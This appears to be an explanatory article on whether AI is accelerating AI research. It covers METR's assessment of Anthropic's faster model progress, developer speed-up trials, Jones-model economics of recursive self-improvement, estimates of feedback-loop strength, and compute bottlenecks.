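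Later polls produced even larger estimates. In October 2026, staff voted with emoji reactions in the company's chat system, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. It had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for several reasons, including the small sample, the wording of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them (METR, 2026).

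OpenAI's researchers are also writing more code and running more experiments, but OpenAI does not expect overall progress to speed up as much, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR tested people's judgement of their own speed in a randomised trial in 2025. Experienced open-source developers did tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and outside experts expected a cut of 38 to 39 per cent. Instead, the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, according to a summary reproduced by the mathematics education site 3Blue1Brown. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them faster.

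The trial used tools from early 2025, before agents could work alone for hours, so it is weak evidence about whether AI slows developers down now. It is still a reason to doubt polls that ask developers how much AI speeds them up. The developers in the trial were wrong even about whether AI had helped them, and it is harder to estimate the size of a speedup, such as fourfold or twelvefold.

METR (2026) reported newer data on developers' speed from a follow-up trial in its February progress report, but many developers had kept out tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the trial could understate its benefit. METR thought the tools had become more helpful than in early 2025 but could not reliably say by how much. A randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure a speed-up, but it becomes harder to run as people come to depend on the tool.

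Even a perfect trial would measure only how quickly people finish tasks. To find out whether AI models are improving faster, researchers have to measure the models themselves.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to do this from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it mostly used to analyse the data. The evaluators saw the scores of unreleased models but did not try the models.

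Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It based this judgement partly on evidence it could not publish.

The main published evidence is a capability index. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

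METR dated each model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which let it include models that the company had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. That reading is harder to defend when the newer internal models are included. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9.

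A jump may still explain part of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph several ways and found that the data also fitted a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, a smaller acceleration than METR's main estimate.

### How the capability index works

Anthropic's index is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes. Averaging the raw percentages would not work well, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and developers don't run every model on every benchmark. Epoch AI's method instead estimates a capability, C, for each model, together with a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a, for each benchmark. It chooses the values that best fit all the known scores, using

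expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope parameter a is 1, a model one unit above that should score 73 per cent, and a model two units above it 88 per cent. A score of 50 per cent on a hard benchmark can therefore indicate greater capability than 90 per cent on an easy one.

The curve also assumes that most tasks in a benchmark cluster around a middle difficulty, with fewer that are very easy or very hard. If a model solves every task easier than its own level, its score depends on how many tasks lie below that level. When a = 1 in the formula above, a rise from 96 to 98 per cent counts for about as much as a rise from 50 to 67 per cent, because a model has to improve a lot to solve the few hardest tasks. If difficulties were spread evenly, the rise from 50 to 67 would count more than eight times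 as much as the rise from 96 to 98.

METR's result depends heavily on this choice. Other assumptions about difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR found most of them fitted the data about equally well. The published confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty, only the uncertainty in each model's score. At 1.1, Anthropic would hardly be going faster. Chalmers had seen the same problem in Good's argument, where the answer could change with the scale used to measure intelligence.

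Anthropic's best models also score close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, so small changes in their scores can change the index a lot. New, harder benchmarks would help, as long as developers also ran older models on them.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make recent growth look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The choice of tasks could also matter. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while the top of Epoch's index depends more on mathematics.

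All these estimates are for tasks whose answers software or a language model can grade. METR was uncertain how far the gains carried over to messier work, and agents have done much worse on tasks that OpenAI's staff give them than on benchmarks.

### How much of the increase came from AI

A company can improve its models faster without AI assistance by hiring more people, buying more chips or discovering a better way to train. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026. It thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

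METR estimated this share by judgement rather than calculation. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR could confidently rule out one rival explanation, faster growth in the computing power used for training. In the interviews, one researcher said that trying out an idea had once taken a day or two of programming, so people left some experiments undone, and that with AI they now tested many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

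The 80 per cent is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If the earlier pace is 1 and the current pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. AI would account for 0.72 of it and everything else for 0.18. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18, so AI makes progress about 1.9/1.18 = 1.6 times as fast. If AI caused only half of the increase, the same calculation gives 1.3.

The strongest public objection to METR's explanation is about timing. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the best scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI's models caused that change, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which they train through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited the change to coding agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's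 models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training about a year after OpenAI did.

This would fit METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It may also help explain why the estimate falls when other developers' models are included, since OpenAI had already sped up during METR's earlier period. METR believes the main cause had changed by October 2026, but a better training method could keep progress fast for a long time, as it seems to have done at OpenAI. Anthropic's continued fast progress is therefore weak evidence that AI is responsible. Further acceleration as the agents improve, without a matching change in training methods or staff, would be better evidence.

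AI still mostly assisted people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon do so.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions but could not describe what Anthropic had removed, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

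There are reasons to trust METR's review: METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it openly complained about what was withheld from readers. One reason for caution is that criticising redactions could affect METR's future access to companies, as METR acknowledged. Another is that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic, though the member declined it and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

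Anthropic had described the speed-up more cautiously in public than in private. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that models from July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

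Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and said OpenAI's more detailed figures should be the standard. Mowshowitz would also have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them.

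Supporters and critics also differed over how surprising the result was. Mowshowitz thought it confirmed what people at the laboratories had been saying for months. Others had expected much less, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, listed most of the same limitations as the critics but still considered the central finding significant.

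That view is reasonable because METR saw far more than any outsider had before, and its conclusion doesn't depend on staff guessing their own productivity. But the public evidence alone is consistent with anything from a small speed-up to almost a tripling, and it isn't enough to determine how much of the change came from AI.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

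Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. If each has contributed half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, because (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If algorithms have contributed two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for further uncertainty and uses a range of two to three.

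Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experimental compute. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important:

rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experimental compute)

With the same experimental compute, four times the labour doubles the rate, and nine times the labour triples it. The range of two to three therefore becomes a range of four to nine for labour. Under the same assumptions, and with algorithms contributing half of all progress, the sizes of speed-up that people have claimed would work out like this:

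| Speed-up of researchers' work | Algorithmic progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

So even if Anthropic's staff were right in March that AI made them four times as productive, the company's models would have been improving only about one and a half times as fast.

The square root is a guess about how well thinking can replace experiments, and it predicts larger gains than the partial speed-up formula. If half of a project is spent waiting for training runs, that formula limits the gain to a factor of two, however fast the researchers become. Cotra's version has no limit, because researchers with more time could design better experiments and get more from the same chips. The two formulas give similar results for small speed-ups but very different results for large ones.

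Cotra then raises the estimate for labour to about ten, because a company that progresses faster also uses up the easy ideas faster. This is close to the twelvefold average in the October polls, but the match is weak support because staff answered those polls loosely and Cotra's figure needs many assumptions. The figure also depends on attributing the whole doubling to AI. If AI makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, the same steps imply that it speeds up researchers' work by about four or five times, before any allowance for harder ideas.

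That allowance would keep growing because Anthropic hires people at roughly the same rate as before. On Cotra's assumptions, AI would have to help more every year just to keep progress at its new pace.

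## When would the loop speed itself up?

AI's help makes research faster, but every discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. The loop speeds itself up only if the help grows faster than the difficulty. Economists have a standard model for comparing the two, and several groups have applied it to AI. METR's note *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a practical reason to make the comparison. METR wants to forecast how capable AI systems will be, and after five years of rapid growth it needs to know whether that growth will accelerate.

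### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe productivity growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, it describes algorithmic efficiency, A. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to reach the same level of capability. The rate at which A improves is

dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is the elasticity of discovery with respect to labour. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.

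The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, θ · L^λ · A^(−β). If β is zero, a fixed team can keep A growing at the same rate forever. If λ and β are both 1, the team must double in size each time A doubles to maintain the same growth rate.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that ideas were getting harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. In their data for the whole US economy, research inputs grew 5.15 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while productivity grew 1.41 per cent a year.

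When A and L both grow at steady rates, β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of L. The return to research, r = λ/β, therefore equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. For the US economy, r is 1.41/5.15, or about 0.27.

### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that the amount of AI labour grows in proportion to A. The reasoning is that if each AI researcher needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many. This stretches the meaning of A, which measures the efficiency of training a model and not of running it, but the two have some causes in common. Replacing L with A in the growth rate gives

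growth rate of A = θ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the doubling times in months are:

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 16 |
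| Third | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 29 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 39 |
| All five | 34 | 60 | 119 |

With r = 2, the infinite series of doubling times adds up to just under 41 months. With r = 0.7, AI still improves AI, and efficiency still rises 32-fold in about ten years, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Acceleration can be slow even when r is above 1, because its pace depends on the gap between λ and β. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses r = 1.25 for software by default, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32. With those values in the formula above, each doubling takes about 95 per cent as long as the last. Five doublings would take 54 months, compared with 60 months without acceleration.

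No real process could follow the r = 2 column forever. Its twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours, and steps that cannot be shortened would end the acceleration, as in Yudkowsky's series of ever-faster computers. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the Jones model puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. With enough researchers, it would allow nearly infinite progress in five minutes, even though some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Algorithmic efficiency may also have a limit, since no method can train a useful model without computation. The Jones model is more useful for judging whether progress would speed up over the next few doublings than for predicting where it would end.

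### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe r directly, so researchers estimate it from past progress. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for five kinds of software, including linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of simple numerical constraints, and SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
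|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges in the last four rows cover 90 per cent of the probability. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and that estimate has a weak basis. It combines the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a published statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

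Stockfish has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of its efficiency and a daily count of the tests that its developers ran. Its efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 2.4. But division is accurate only when both have settled into steady growth. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to the same data, they got 0.83. Only the first estimate is above 1, the level at which this kind of research could accelerate.

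For the other four fields, they had only an average rate of progress and the number of people publishing papers, so they could not test whether the Jones model suited those fields. Even with 66 years of US data, they could not rule out that Bloom's measure of research input had no effect on productivity.

Cunningham and colleagues cite this work, together with a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, for the finding that a larger stock of algorithms does not by itself make discovery accelerate. This means β is above zero, so progress slows if the amount of labour stays the same. r can still be above 1, because that only requires β to be smaller than λ. Forethought, the research group that published Eth and Davidson's report, gives about a 50 per cent chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration, in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*

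For language models, Ho and Whitfill estimated r in two ways. Counting published papers as the input gave a central estimate above 1, higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning. Their other method used the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025, giving computing power two-thirds of the weight because it made up about two-thirds of research spending:

r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

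The 1.1 is the annual growth of algorithmic efficiency, the 1.3 is the growth of computing power, and the 0.85 is the growth of staff, all on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI also uses ideas from researchers elsewhere, whose numbers and computing power probably grew more slowly. Counting them would lower the estimated growth of inputs and raise r.

A larger correction lowers the estimates instead. They come from years when labour and computing power grew together, but in a loop driven by software alone, only AI labour would grow. If labour accounts for a third of research input, r/3 rather than r must exceed 1, and it is below 1 for all three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. The size of this correction depends on how well extra labour can make up for limited computing power, which is still disputed.

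### The strength of the whole loop

The Jones model treats better AI as more researchers, but a better model is also a more capable researcher. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by following an improvement around the loop through three links, each with its own elasticity:

- Return to research: how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1 per cent of extra research effort. This is r, which they take to be 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.
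- Response of capability: how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. They use 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- Response of research: how much research effort, counting both its amount and its quality, rises when AI becomes more capable. They found almost no direct evidence for this number.

The strength of the loop is the product of these three factors. Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if the product is above 1, but each trip round the loop adds less than the one before if it is below 1.

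They define capability as the exponential of the index, so an elasticity of 6.5 means that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points, and a gain of roughly 15 per cent raises it by one point. For the loop to sustain itself, that point must make research about 15 per cent more productive. With a return of 1, this eventually yields another 15 per cent gain in efficiency and another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to sustain the loop, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

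To estimate what a point has actually been worth, they started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI had made research four times as productive by then, as Anthropic's staff estimated of their own work in March 2026, each point was worth about 9 per cent, because 1.09^16 is about 4. The loop's strength is then

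1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

or roughly 0.6, so the loop was not self-sustaining over that period.

### How the answer moves

This is a rough calculation, as its authors say. The fourfold gain came from a poll about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points came from a different model. The gain also describes people's output, which is only one part of research effort. The next table changes one assumption at a time and applies the same formula.

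| Assumption | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| Original values | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Research effort grew fivefold a year, not threefold | 0.38 |
| AI doubled research effort instead of quadrupling it | 0.28 |

The tenfold figure is the highest published estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list for the whole process of building a model, and it would be enough to make the loop self-sustaining. But if AI has only doubled research effort, even tenfold growth gives a strength of 0.59. Cotra's square-root rule implies a doubling when people become four times as productive and experimental compute stays the same. On these numbers, the loop is probably below the threshold, though nobody has measured it well enough to be sure.

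The original calculation would have reached 1 only if AI had made research nearly 12 times as productive over those 16 points. Anthropic's staff gave an average of about 12 in October, but that was for a newer internal model that presumably scores higher on the index.

An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If AI made research only 1.2 times as productive over the first eight points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last eight, each later point would raise research productivity by about 16 per cent and the loop's strength would be 0.98. Cunningham and colleagues think that research is becoming more responsive to capability. They point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could do almost nothing useful in a laboratory.

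They also describe a way to estimate the response of research without asking anyone how productive they feel. It depends on two things: how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one, and what share of research spending goes on running AI systems. Using older studies, they put the first number at between 0.15 and 0.3. The response of research is the product of the two, so the loop reaches 1 when

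share of spending > 1 / (6.5 × 0.3) ≈ 51 per cent

At the lower value of 0.15, the share would have to exceed 100 per cent, which is impossible. The method assumes that laboratories divide their money efficiently, and the studies behind the range are outdated. Still, it suggests that a self-sustaining loop would require AI researchers to be one of a laboratory's largest costs. No laboratory publishes this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but that part may still be small if it started out tiny.

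The links could also weaken if agents mostly pick the easy improvements, because extra AI labour would then soon be worth less than the calculation assumes. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and it continued to bring gains at higher levels of spending.

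The value of 6.5 is less certain than it looks, because it comes from how capability rose with training compute. Applying it to algorithms assumes that doubling efficiency helps a model as much as doubling the computing power used to train it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best algorithms show more of their advantage at large scale, which counts against this assumption. With a fixed supply of chips, better algorithms might bring smaller gains. But developers may have favoured algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. Researchers who expected no more chips might look for different algorithms.

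Even a loop above the threshold might accelerate only some abilities. The loop depends on AI continuing to improve at finding better algorithms, work that software can often score. The same improvements might help much less with work such as running a company or judging a legal dispute, for which useful data are scarcer. Benchmark scores in programming and mathematics could then accelerate while the wider economy changed slowly.

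### Loops that run through money and chips

All these calculations leave out what AI companies earn. A more capable model brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data to help produce the next model. If a company buys chips with money its AI has earned, the growth in chips comes from inside the loop. But AI companies currently pay for much of their research with investors' money, so a large part of that growth still comes from outside.

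Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model adds the strengths of these loops together. A research loop of 0.56 would need another 0.44 from the economic loops to pass the threshold. They don't estimate the strength of the economic loops, because there is little evidence of how much economic output rises with each gain in capability. They expect the economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

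Forethought gives better odds to loops that involve hardware. It puts the chance that AI-designed chips alone would sustain acceleration at about 65 per cent, and the chance for AI-driven chip production at about 80 per cent. Both judgements assume that AI can do the research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere make growth infinite, on paper, within six years. That result is weak evidence of how strong the loop is while people still do much of the research.

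### Faster progress below the threshold

METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before may seem to conflict with a loop strength below 1. The two fit together because outside inputs are still growing. Let the growth of staff and chips produce one unit of progress a year without any help from AI, and let s be the strength of the loop. Progress p then includes that unit plus whatever the loop returns:

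p = 1 + s × p, so p = 1/(1 − s)

With a strength of 0.5, the pace settles at twice what it would have been without the loop, and with 0.56, at about 2.3 times. If the company stopped hiring and buying chips, the pace would gradually fall, as in the r = 0.7 column above.

The previous section's rough estimate was that AI's own contribution makes the pace about 1.6 times as fast. If the pace has settled, that corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.4. But the pace may still be rising as the loop gets stronger, and one year of data isn't enough to tell which is the case.

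Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by a different route:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing and training, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. If a gain could make research 10 per cent more productive, 60 per cent of that benefit reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 8 per cent harder, then R is 0.6 × 10/8 = 0.75. In the Jones model with AI labour, the benefit is λ and the added difficulty is β, so R equals r.

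This formula does not include the number of staff or the amount of computing power. In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, doubling both makes progress faster but leaves R unchanged. A laboratory can therefore progress quickly even if its loop is weak. Another could pass R = 1 without anyone noticing, because the extra growth is very small when R is only just above 1. Growth also depends on how long each cycle takes. If a better model takes six months to help produce its successor and R is 1.5, a small advantage can grow by at most half every six months, however many researchers the laboratory has.

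In Burtsev's simulations, even a weak feedback loop speeds up progress considerably. Progress gets harder near a fixed limit in all of them. Without feedback, AI reaches an assumed level of general competence after 24 years and a much higher level after 96. In the weakest feedback scenario, R never rises above about 0.18, but the times shorten to about 21 and 74 years. With stronger feedback, R passes 1 slightly and briefly, and the times fall to about 13 and 25 years. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so these times are not forecasts.

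Measuring one laboratory at a time may also miss part of the loop. Suppose two laboratories each have a strength of 0.6 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's published papers, tools and former employees. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, with a strength of 1.1.

The most useful missing number is how much each new model adds to research effort compared with the previous one. More benchmark scores would not be enough to measure this, but a laboratory could run a randomised trial in which some teams used the new model and others kept the old one. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. This would be a cheaper way to find out how much labour can achieve without more chips.

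## What could slow or stop the loop?

People often use the word "bottleneck" for limits that lead to very different forecasts. Suppose AI systems do nearly all of a laboratory's research. If training a new model takes three months, the laboratory can train at most four in a row each year, which limits the loop's speed but doesn't stop it. If the algorithms are already as efficient as they can be, more research can't improve them and the loop ends. If the laboratory has run out of chips, progress slows only until it can afford more.

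The calculations of loop strength already allow for ideas getting harder to find. Other limits could weaken the loop while it is running.

### More researchers but no more chips

An AI researcher can think of an experiment in seconds, but running it may take a thousand chips for a day. If the chips are already busy, adding more AI researchers may only lengthen the queue.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If careful thought can pick out the few trials worth running, research labour can substitute for experimental compute. But if every idea needs its own large trial, the two are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra labour is useless without more compute.

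Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. A standard formula for total research effort is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is experimental compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, extra labour multiplies research effort by these amounts:

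| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The row for σ = 1 shows Cotra's square-root rule. In the bottom two rows, research effort soon stops growing, no matter how many AI researchers the laboratory runs.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method compares compute per employee with wages relative to the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using six times as much compute per employee, σ is about 2.58, because 2^2.58 is about 6. If compute per employee doesn't change,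 σ is zero.

One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 2.58 when it measured compute as raw computing power, which makes the two strong substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when the study instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the leading models. A negative elasticity is impossible in the study's theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

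The two results conflict because computing power got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If chips become ten times cheaper per calculation but the leading model needs 100 times as many calculations, a trial as large as that model costs ten times as much as before. Over the same years, companies shifted their spending from staff to compute. If the input is computing power, this looks like switching to a substitute that was getting cheaper. If the input is large experiments, companies kept paying for something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

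The data are not good enough to show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. If that ratio was wrong by the same amount every year, the estimates wouldn't be affected, but if the true ratio changed over time, both could be distorted. The assumption matters most for the count of experiments, which it fixes at the same value for every company and year. The estimate of 2.58 also fell to 0.89, slightly on the complements side, when they calculated compute prices differently.

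If labour and compute are complements, a loop driven by software alone can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The main reply is that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. If they can extrapolate reliably from trials a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed advantage of this kind would only delay the limit. But if AI systems kept getting better at extrapolating, the number of useful experiments could keep rising without more chips.

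Epoch AI estimates that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. This share doesn't determine σ, since a company might run that many experiments because they are indispensable or because running them is easier than thinking harder.

AI agents that do research also need chips to run. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent, for example, agents ended up using about a tenth of the chips that could have run experiments. OpenAI presumably thought this was worthwhile, but it was also buying more chips, so it may not have run fewer experiments.

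### When small trials mislead

Extrapolating from small models works only if improvements are equally effective in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that this wasn't true of the largest improvements. At small scale, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023, whereas an earlier estimate for the whole field was 22,000-fold. When they reconstructed the gain at the scale of 2023's leading models, 88 per cent of it, measured in logarithms, came from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, both of which improve efficiency more in larger models.

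A laboratory therefore has to test promising ideas at several sizes, as Lion's inventors did. Suppose it tests 100 ideas, each with a thousandth of the compute of a final training run, then the best ten with a hundredth each and the best two with a tenth each. The total is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4 of a final run. If agents propose 1,000 ideas and the laboratory keeps the same proportions, the tests use as much compute as four final runs. The laboratory could save compute by keeping fewer ideas after the small trials, but then it would be more likely to discard an idea like the Transformer.

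The gains from different improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from each of several changes separately, and multiplying those gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over their older model. When they made all the changes together, the improvement was 7.9-fold. An agent that finds twenty small improvements in separate trials may end up with a much smaller total gain than it would get by multiplying the individual gains.

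Scale also makes it harder to tell how much researchers are discovering. A mixture-of-experts Transformer, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text, is about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any size. But its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year if models keep getting larger at the usual rate, even if nobody invents anything. Some of what economists count as algorithmic progress may therefore come from buying more chips. If so, the estimates of r are too high for a laboratory whose supply of chips is fixed.

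Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. If AI researchers raise A to 1,000 and T stays at 100, C is still 10,000, so the better algorithms add no capability until T also rises. If T then doubles to 200, C rises to 40,000.

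The real relationship is probably less extreme. Academic labs, which have few chips, already look for algorithms that work well in small runs. But nobody knows how much these algorithms could achieve, because the companies with most of the money have had little reason to look for them.

### Chips, power and money

A successful AI company can ease a chip shortage by buying more chips. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all uses in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before.

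A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply of chips if the company takes a larger share of that supply. The leading laboratories still have room to do this because, according to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably doesn't go to their models. Once they can't increase their share any further, they can sustain that growth only if the world builds chips and data centres faster, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

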